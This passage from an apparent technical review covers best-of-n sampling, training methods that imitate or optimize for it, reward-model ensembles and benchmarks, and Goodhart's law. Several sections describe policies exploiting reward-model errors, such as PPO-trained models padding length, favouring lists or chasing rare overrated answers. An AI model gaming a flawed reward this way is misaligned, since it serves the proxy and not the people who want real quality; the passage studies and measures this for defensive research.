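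Programming problems help isolate the loss of variety, because automatic tests can replace the reward model both in training and in choosing among answers. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B coding model on about 2,500 competition problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value function and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem.

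On held-out problems from the same collection, CodeContests, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. But pass@128, the share with at least one correct solution in 128 attempts, fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a second problem set, single-attempt success rose from 21.1% to 26.8% and pass@128 fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. The model's entropy also shifted towards zero. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken best-of-n even without a learned reward model to exploit, although the drops here were small.

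### Training a model to be sampled many times

Nakano and colleagues had named a reinforcement learning objective suited to best-of-n as a direction for future research. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, developed one. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of a single answer. Their method maximizes

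average of R(x, y), where y is the answer with the highest r(x, y) among n samples from the policy.

R is the true reward, such as whether the solution to a math problem is correct, and r is the score from a verifier, a model that predicts R.

The effect is clearest with a perfect verifier and answers that are either right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability s, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. The slope of this expression, n(1 − s)^(n−1), measures how much a small increase in s helps. At n = 32, the slope is 23 for a problem that the policy solves once in 100 attempts, and practically zero for one that it solves half the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes s itself, so the slope is 1 for both problems. Training for best-of-32 therefore concentrates on hard problems and does little to make the policy repeat solutions that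 already work.

Chow and colleagues tested several versions of the method on Google's Gemma 2B model. The table gives the best result for each measure.

| Test | What selects the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one answer | no selection | 22% | 26% |
| MATH, best-of-32 | learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH, best-of-32 | answer key | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval (programming), best-of-16 | automatic tests | 61.6% | 67.1% |

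Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8% and slightly lowered the MATH figure with the answer key.

On MATH, the model wrote at least one correct solution for 60% of the problems even before training, but the learned verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8%, so a lack of variety was not the main obstacle. The version of the method that trained with this verifier raised the 26.8% figure without significantly raising the 60% figure. It probably taught the model to avoid wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

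This approach addresses both of WebGPT's problems, since the verifier selects the answer but the true reward grades it. However, it needs a true reward during training, such as the answer key to a math problem. WebGPT's paragraph-length answers had only human judgments and a model that predicted them.

Bagirov and colleagues worked with rewards that can take intermediate values, such as the share of tests passed. Their objective, max@k, is the expected highest reward among k answers. To estimate its gradient, they sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and consider every possible group of k. Each answer receives credit for the highest reward in every group that contains it. With the answers sorted from lowest to highest reward, the credit for answer i is

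credit(i) = [ C(i − 1, k − 1) × r(i) + Σ (j > i) C(j − 2, k − 2) × r(j) ] / C(n, k)

The first term counts the groups in which answer i is the best, and the sum counts those in which a better answer j is. As in WebGPT's estimator, nobody has to list the groups. For the four crow answers and k = 2, the credits are as follows:

| Answer | Score minus average | max@2 credit | Credit minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
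| B: feed them daily at one spot | +0.9 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| D: peanuts every morning | +0.4 | 0.53 | +0.02 |
| A: leave some food outside | −0.3 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| C: crows cannot learn this | −1.0 | 0.42 | −0.10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes C more than three times as heavily as A. Max@2 penalizes them equally, because a terrible answer does no more harm than a mediocre one when the other answer in the pair is better. Almost all the positive reinforcement goes to B.

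The estimate is unbiased when the algorithm uses each batch of answers for a single update, a case that *Pass@K Policy Optimization* had already covered. Bagirov and colleagues extended the estimate to several updates per batch, which PPO also makes so that it needs fewer samples. The exact correction for the changing policy would take exponential time to compute, so they approximate it by assuming that each answer's probability has changed only slightly.

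The next table compares training methods by the average share of tests that the best attempt passed.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary RL, one epoch | 39.7% | 68.8% | 33.9% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary RL, three updates per batch, one epoch | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
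| Ordinary RL, three updates per batch, four epochs | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| max@k, three updates per batch, one epoch | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the two runs with three updates per batch and one epoch. With 128 attempts, max@k scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.7 points on CodeContests and 0.8 points on LiveCodeBench. With one attempt, it scored lower by 3.1 and 0.5 points. Four epochs of ordinary reinforcement learning gave the best LiveCodeBench result at 128 attempts, so whether reinforcement learning reduces best-of-n quality depends on the problems and the details of training.

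### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A model trained for max@k still needs many samples for each query. The alternative is to train the policy to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-n would select.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers. It minimizes the average of −log π(y | x), where y is the best of n answers from the base policy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the solution is exactly the best-of-n policy. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight chat model this way. Meta used the technique again for Llama 3, typically drawing 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and using a reward model to choose the one for fine-tuning (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

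Fine-tuning on winners alone wastes data, because it discards the other n − 1 answers. When Gui and colleagues tried it with n = 8, they saw only marginal improvement. Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst answer. Its loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

α × (−log π(best)) + (1 − α) × (G − T)²

Here G is the change in log[ π(best) / π(worst) ] relative to the base policy. The target T is the average of G under the true best-of-n policy. T equals (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.1 nats for n = 8.

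Neither term works well by itself. The squared term constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so the policy can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls more. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. The −log π(best) term prevents this by keeping the best answer likely.

Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8B model on dialogue and summarization and compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, which learn directly from pairs of answers. In dialogue, the BoNBoN model beat the base policy about 85% of the time. DPO and IPO had to change the base policy much more to reach comparable win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of the answers. But Gui and colleagues used the same reward model to select the training answers and score the results, so the experiment measures how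 well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n, not whether people prefer its answers. They also did not compare BoNBoN with PPO.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to match the whole best-of-n distribution. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it can measure the policy's distance from that distribution in two ways. The forward KL averages over best-of-n's answers and is large when the policy rarely gives some of them. The backward KL averages over the policy's answers and is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-n almost never returns.

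Suppose best-of-n gives two good answers almost 50% each and a bad answer 0.01%. Two imperfect imitations have the following divergences:

| Policy | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First good answer 99%, second 0.99%, bad answer 0.01% | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Each good answer 40%, bad answer 20% | 0.22 | 1.34 |

The forward KL favors the second policy despite its bad answers, while the backward KL favors the first despite its lack of variety. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

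(1 − β) × KL(best-of-n from policy) + β × KL(policy from best-of-n)

Minimizing the forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-n selects, while minimizing the backward KL amounts to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of an answer's quantile as the reward and a KL penalty coefficient of 1/(n − 1). In a summarization test with n = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both, whereas training on either one alone mainly reduced that one. A related method, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, uses only the backward KL.

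Imitating best-of-64 directly would require many samples per training prompt. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by imitating best-of-2 in rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy. Two rounds give best-of-4 of the original policy, and six give best-of-64. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, compares the policy with a slowly moving average of its own past weights. For each prompt, it needs one answer from the policy and two from the averaged model.

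J-BOND has only two answers to compare against, too few to estimate a quantile well. It therefore gives the policy's answer a reward of −log 16 if that answer scores below both, and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, the logarithm of its quantile, 0.5.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE (a simpler policy gradient method than PPO) did with any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Developers do not have to fix n in advance with J-BOND, but the effective n doubles with each round, so they still have to decide when to stop. Ten more rounds after best-of-64 would bring the effective n to 65,536, which is past the peak of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves.

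When a model browses for information, best-of-n can choose among several searches after seeing their results. A policy trained to imitate best-of-n also cannot reproduce this advantage, because it runs only once.

### How many queries pay for the training?

A model that imitates best-of-n perfectly saves n − 1 answers on every query. The training pays for itself once the number of queries exceeds

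training cost / [(n − 1) × cost per answer].

Suppose generating and scoring an answer costs one cent, and training costs $10,000. These prices are invented, but they are consistent with a project like BoNBoN, for which Gui and colleagues drew eight answers for each of about 107,000 dialogue prompts. At one cent per answer, that would cost about $8,500.

| Best-of-n that the trained model equals | Saving per query | Queries needed to recover $10,000 |
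|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | $0.03 | 333,000 |
| n = 16 | $0.15 | 67,000 |
| n = 64 | $0.63 | 16,000 |

The relevant n is the one whose quality the trained model matches, which may be lower than the n it was trained to imitate. True best-of-8 beats the base policy 89% of the time (8/9), judged by the score used for selection. BoNBoN's win rate of about 85% corresponds to an n between 5 and 6.

The same correction matters for WebGPT. PPO's answers were only about as good as best-of-4's, so PPO saved three episodes per question, and these savings would equal the compute of the PPO run only after about 80,000 questions. The earlier estimate of roughly 4,000 questions compared PPO with best-of-64, which uses 63 extra episodes per question.

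Training costs can also recur. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that learning-based methods must retrain the language model whenever preferences change, while best-of-n needs only a new reward model. A developer who retrains every month must reach the break-even number of queries every month to recover the cost. A popular chatbot easily gets that many queries, but a specialized tool with a few thousand users may not.

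### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often use both methods, at different stages. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning models, describes a sequence that starts with reinforcement learning. The trained model then generates many answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and developers mix them with other data for another round of supervised fine-tuning, often on around 800,000 examples in total. Because best-of-n is used here to produce training data, the final model generates only one answer to each user's question.

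OpenAI has returned to reinforcement learning for web research, the kind of task WebGPT was built for. According to *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI trained its research agent on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods it used for its reasoning model o1.

Agents trained with reinforcement learning can still benefit from repeated attempts. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) studies how to choose among several completed searches for the same question. The usual method is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. TRACE instead trains a small network to score each search. Zhou, Xiong and Tan tested both methods on base, supervised fine-tuned and reinforcement learning versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each at 7B and 14B parameters. With 16 attempts, TRACE beat voting for all six models. The reinforcement learning models'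 attempts therefore still differed enough for better selection to help.

TRACE's network links searches that found the same passage or document, so evidence from one attempt can affect the score of another. It then scores each answer using the searches and evidence from the attempt that produced it, and returns the highest-scoring answer.

TRACE averaged 78.6% on three longer web-research benchmarks, 3.1 points above majority voting. On short factual questions, choosing among eight attempts by the base models came within 0.4 points of majority voting over 64. A better selector can therefore save about as much computation as substantial extra training would.

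The selector in TRACE is a model trained on labels of which answers were correct, not on human preferences. It also uses the number of attempts that agree on an answer. Both signals suit questions with short answers. WebGPT wrote paragraph-length explanations, for which two good answers rarely match word for word and there is no answer key to supply the labels. A system for such questions still needs human preferences, or a model trained to predict them, to choose among its attempts.

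## How is best-of-n used to test reward models and remedies for overoptimization?

Best-of-n has become a standard way to test whether a reward model's scores stay reliable when a system searches hard for high-scoring answers. Developers use this test even for reward models they intend to use with PPO.

### Why researchers start with best-of-n

If a PPO run produces bad answers, the reward model may have overrated them, but the cause could also be the learning rate, the KL penalty, the value function or a bug, and finding out takes more training runs. Best-of-n doesn't update the policy's weights, so the same policy writes the answers at every n. If the selected answers get worse on average as n grows, the reward model must be ranking bad answers above better ones.

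Best-of-n is also convenient. Liu, Shi and Sun note that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Its main setting is n, the formula from earlier gives an upper bound on its KL divergence, and WebGPT's estimator gives results for every n from one pool of answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a base policy and a set of test prompts, and sample a large pool of answers to each prompt.
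2. Score every answer with the proxy reward model.
3. Score the answers with a gold reward model, or check whether they are correct if the task allows it.
4. For each n, calculate the winners' average proxy and gold scores, and plot both against n or the KL bound.
5. Train the same policy with PPO against the same proxy, and plot the gold score as training proceeds.

To test a remedy, researchers repeat the procedure from step 2 with the modified reward model. They can reuse the answers and their gold scores, whereas PPO requires a new run for every reward model and every setting. A large n still takes a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

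Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, turned the procedure into a benchmark that needs less compute, with only 32 answers per prompt. They used tasks with checkable answers and summarized each curve of score against n by its highest point, its value at n = 32 and its average squared distance from a perfect selector's score. If the highest point comes before n = 32, the reward model has been overoptimized. This happened with many reward models on a set of programming problems, so serious ranking errors can appear at quite small n.

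Frick and colleagues also say that 32 samples shift the policy about as far as PPO does. That seems doubtful as a general rule, because the formula gives at most 2.5 nats for n = 32, while WebGPT's PPO policies ended 7 to 12 nats from their base policies.

Best-of-n can also measure the benefit of reinforcement learning, by showing how many samples from the base policy are needed to match one answer from the trained model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth* (2026) makes this comparison for image generators. It cites concurrent work by Wang and Ying, who found that the gains from reinforcement learning shrink or reverse when n is large.

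### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models together should be harder to exploit than one if each makes different mistakes. Coste and colleagues tested this with a setup like Gao and colleagues', in which a large gold model labels the training data for smaller proxies. They used a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold model and proxies with 7M, 44M or 1.3B parameters. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

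Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The team combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are conservative because they lower an answer's score when the proxies' scores differ.

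The table applies the three rules to invented scores for the crow question, with a multiple of 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: feed them daily at one spot | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 1.39 |
| F: crows always repay food with jewelry | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 6.2 | 1.60 | 0.3 | −1.05 |
| G: a long list of vague tips | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 2.20 | 2.0 | 2.19 |

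One proxy scores F far too high, which puts F ahead of B on the mean, but both conservative rules rank B above F. None of the rules helps with G, which all five proxies score too high.

With best-of-n, the conservative rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, all three kinds of ensemble scored up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy with clean labels, and up to 70% or 75% higher with noisy ones (the paper gives both figures). A developer with a single proxy could instead stop at a smaller n, before its gold score falls, and would then gain less from switching to an ensemble.

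Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single proxy, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward.

The conservative rules helped, perhaps because they kept PPO away from answers the proxies disagreed about. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, so the policy was moving towards answers that only some proxies rated highly. When PPO's objective also penalized variance, the increase was only about 20%.

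Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and clearly better than ensembles of three. Ensembling also added to the gains from a larger proxy or more training data. Because the proxies share one pretrained model, building an ensemble takes much less compute than pretraining a larger model, although each proxy has to score every answer.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 from scratch with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

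The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Best-of-n therefore reveals differences between reward models that held-out accuracy misses.

For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model judged the best-of-n winners against single answers from the base policy:

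| Reward model used for selection (3B parameters each) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

With PPO, which moved the policy much further, some of the judge's scores fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs. A second judge, a PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data, detected more of these declines. The first judge was trained on the same data as the proxies and probably shared some of their errors, which is a risk for any gold model trained this way.

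Eisenstein and colleagues also measured specific patterns that PPO exploited. In the human dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

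Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, as with answer G above. Disagreement among the members is a useful warning when answers are hard to tell apart, but far from the training data the members can all be wrong in the same direction. When that happens, conservative rules have no disagreement to penalize.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other about best-of-n, because Eisenstein and colleagues tested it only up to n = 64 and measured these habits in policies trained with PPO. Their results still cast doubt on how far the success in Coste and colleagues' experiments carries over to human preferences. Randomly reversed labels produce scattered errors, which ensembles average out well, but human labels can also give every proxy the same bias.

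Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem that separates errors that vary between reward models from bias that the models share. Suppose m reward models come from independent runs of one training process, and an ideal optimizer maximizes their average score with a KL penalty. As m grows, the gold reward approaches what the optimizer would achieve with the average of all possible runs, and the expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√m. If that average equals the gold reward, the result approaches the ideal policy. Otherwise, adding more models does not remove the shared bias.

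For example, suppose the error in each model's score has a variance of 1, half of it shared across models and half independent. Averaging the scores of five models reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5.

The theorem covers only the plain average, not the conservative rules, and it gives little guidance on how large an ensemble must be. In the worst case, the bound includes a constant of exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible absolute score and β is the KL penalty coefficient. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, this constant is almost five billion.

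### Improving a single reward model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to make one reward model more reliable instead of training several. A reward model's scoring layer starts from random weights, and training it can distort the features that the language model learned in pretraining. This distortion makes the reward model less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

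Their reward model keeps the original output layer next to the scoring layer. The scoring layer is trained on comparisons and the output layer is trained to write text, so the features they share must remain useful for both. The simplest version, which trains the output layer to make the preferred answers more likely, was the most stable.

Yang and colleagues tested reward models with 2B and 7B parameters, first using best-of-n up to n = 405 and then PPO. In the 7B best-of-n test, the modified reward model reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary one. Ensembles of three also helped, but less. Under PPO, gold scores began to fall early in training with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the modified ones. They conclude that PPO exploits the same reward models more readily than best-of-n does.

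### Do best-of-n results predict PPO results?

The remedies generally helped with both best-of-n and PPO, but some problems appeared only with PPO. Two studies from 2025 contain enough paired results to check how well the results of one method predict those of the other.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on math problems. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold scores up to n = 1,024, then measured the degree of overoptimization as

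γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) / (area under the gold curve).

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. γ was strongly related to accuracy with best-of-64 and explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO (r² > 0.7). Some reward models were not used in PPO because they were hard to use with it.

The scores they list for each reward model also allow a direct comparison of best-of-64 and PPO. The correlation between accuracy with best-of-64 and accuracy after PPO is 0.85, both across the 10 reward models tried with a math-specialized 7B policy and across the nine tried with Llama 3 8B. But the differences between reward models were much smaller under PPO. With the math policy, accuracy ranged from 26% to 56% under best-of-64 and only from 26% to 30% after PPO. A reward model that is 10 points better under best-of-64 would, on average, be only about 1.2 points better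 under PPO.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a less dependable relationship. In this benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, mostly on new prompts from real users. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance averaged over seven tasks.

They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model based on Llama 3.1, which averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used to evaluate PPO. The best-of-16 tests used a different set of tasks, so their scores can be compared only with one another.

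| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good models, matched to the policy and its prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor models, also matched | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model that scored highest under best-of-16, at 56.4, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5 when used for PPO. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is related to the policy but comes from a different line of fine-tuning. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. PPO worked about equally well with all nine of the good, matched models.

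The correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results therefore depends on which reward models are included. Calculated from individual scores, it is 0.85 across all 17 reward models, because the worst ones do badly under both methods. It falls to −0.54 without the three poor models, and is about −0.1 among the nine good, matched models. These best-of-16 results would not have helped a developer choose between decent reward models for PPO.

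It is unclear why a mismatch hurts PPO so much. The mismatched reward models were good at choosing among the starting policy's answers, so the problem probably comes from the size of their score differences or from the answers that appear later in training. A mismatch is not always harmful. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments, T5-based reward models successfully trained a PaLM 2 policy. Kim and colleagues also used many reward models from different model families than their policies but found a strong correlation, perhaps because their reward models differed so widely in quality.

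Similar problems affect benchmarks that compare fixed answers without running best-of-n. Scores on *RM-Bench* (2024) track best-of-n gains in math and programming, but Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF. Kim and colleagues found that in RewardBench's math section, the correct solutions were short and written by people, while the wrong ones were long and written by GPT-4, so a reward model could score well just by preferring short answers.

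They also found that the best way to score a benchmark depends on its purpose. A metric that required every correct answer to outscore every wrong one better predicted best-of-n performance, since a single overrated answer can be selected. For PPO, the share of correct–wrong pairs ranked in the right order predicted performance better. PPO learns from the scores of all its sampled answers, so one misranked answer matters less.

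### Choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning

A best-of-n test can reliably identify very bad reward models. The worst one in Malik and colleagues' experiments scored 20.8 with best-of-16, and PPO against it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. But a mediocre best-of-n score is not a good reason to reject a reward model. PPO against another reward model, which scored 48.0 with best-of-16, raised the policy's average to 60.2, among the best results.

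A good best-of-n result is evidence about the reward model only for the kinds of answers that the base policy already writes fairly often. If 8% of its answers are lists, at least one of 32 samples will be a list 93% of the time, so best-of-32 can reveal whether the reward model overrates lists. A fault that appears in one answer per million would turn up in only about 1.2% of pools of 12,500 answers. PPO can still make such an answer common, because each of its many small updates makes slightly more extreme versions of a rewarded habit more likely.

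Best-of-n also ignores the size of the score differences, which can determine how fast PPO learns, as Razin and colleagues showed. Testers can measure the variance of the scores using the same pool of answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a fuller check that also requires no training. They reweight the pool by the proxy scores, as in their frontier calculation, but average the gold scores to estimate the true quality that an ideal KL-penalized optimizer would reach with that proxy. The estimate needs many more samples when the KL penalty is weak, which is when overoptimization is most likely.

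Neither check covers answers missing from the pool or the quirks of a real PPO run, so a developer still needs a trial run with the actual policy and prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use the training recipe of the reward model with the highest benchmark score to build a new one from their own model, rather than simply downloading the top scorer.

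## Why can drawing more samples make the answer worse?

Each extra sample could be a better answer, but it could also be a bad answer that the reward model overrates. As n grows, the selected answer comes from a smaller fraction at the top of the reward model's ranking, so errors there matter more, even if the reward model is accurate everywhere else.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues discuss their overoptimization curves using a taxonomy that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. It divides failures of a proxy into four types:

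- **Regressional:** the score is true quality plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** the score tracks quality on ordinary answers but not on extreme ones. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
- **Causal:** the score relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
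- **Adversarial:** the policy actively manipulates the score.

Gao and colleagues use the formula d(α − βd) for best-of-n. They attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold rewards to regressional errors, and they think extremal errors cause most of the later fall in the gold reward. Causal errors would look much like regressional ones in their data, and they considered their models too weak for adversarial behavior.

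### Noise slows the gain but does not reverse it

Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest score among 64 draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-64 raises the score by an average of 3.3 points.

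Only half of that is real. For normal distributions centered on zero, the average true quality of answers with score s is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's true quality is 1.7 points above average and its error makes up the other 1.7.

More noise reduces the gain further. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the winner's score would reflect true quality on average, and best-of-64 would improve true quality by 0.74 points. But this fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, and raising n increases both. Independent normal noise therefore cannot produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

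### Rare, very large errors

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance that it exceeds a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. A very high score then usually comes from a huge error rather than from good quality combined with a moderate error.

A reward model might score 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly and give the remaining one a bonus unrelated to its quality. The bonus is at least 100 points and follows a power law, so that one in eight bonuses exceeds 200 points and one in 1,000 exceeds 1,000 points. The table compares this reward model with the noisy one above.

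| n | Normal error: winner's score | Normal error: true quality | Rare large errors: chance of an overrated sample | Rare large errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

When the reward model makes rare large errors, true quality peaks at about 2.3 near n = 140 and then falls back to the base policy's average of zero. This reward model still orders about 99.9% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy one, so accuracy on typical pairs is a poor predictor of true quality at large n.

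*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers that score above a threshold falls back to the base level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead light enough and quality has no upper limit, that average grows without bound. Best-of-n with a large n is close to selecting above a high threshold, so these theorems apply to it approximately.

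*Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how fast the gain from best-of-n declines. If the chance of an error above t shrinks like 1/t³, taking eight times as many samples eventually halves the remaining gain. If it shrinks like 1/t², four times as many are enough. With normally distributed errors, more samples keep helping, but very slowly. If answers are either right or wrong, the failure rate then falls more slowly than any negative power of n.

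Kwa and colleagues' best-known result concerns policies held near the base policy by a KL penalty or limit. Suppose the score's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives an answer with an error above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has an average score about 15 points higher than the base policy's, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer with an error above one million once in 100,000 cases, its average score is still about 15 points higher, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. A policy can raise its average score as far as one likes in this way with almost no KL divergence, while true quality stays at the base level. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

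Best-of-n cannot fully exploit this loophole because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. The first of these policies makes answers with errors above 1,000 ten million times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails but not power laws. For that class, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n.

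### Errors that depend on quality

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters. The 7B model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat but were ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The 1.4B model's scores on random strings looked approximately normal. The team also searched for token sequences that the 7B model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points.

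Independent errors should not cause a decline if their tails are light. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depend on quality, although they say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

One of their examples shows how dependence between error and quality can limit the benefit. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers more than one standard deviation from the average receive exact scores, and the rest receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Even so, almost every extremely high score belongs to an answer no more than one standard deviation above average. Average quality is about 0.74 among answers that score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score above 3. At much higher thresholds it rises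 again towards 1 but never passes it, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep growing.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a similar effect for answers that are right or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

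n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ].

The crossover point n* is very sensitive to σ_w, the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores. If correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 270,000 when σ_w is 1.2, about 260 when it is 1.3, and 7 when it is 1.5. The first two cases would look nearly the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

### Measured declines

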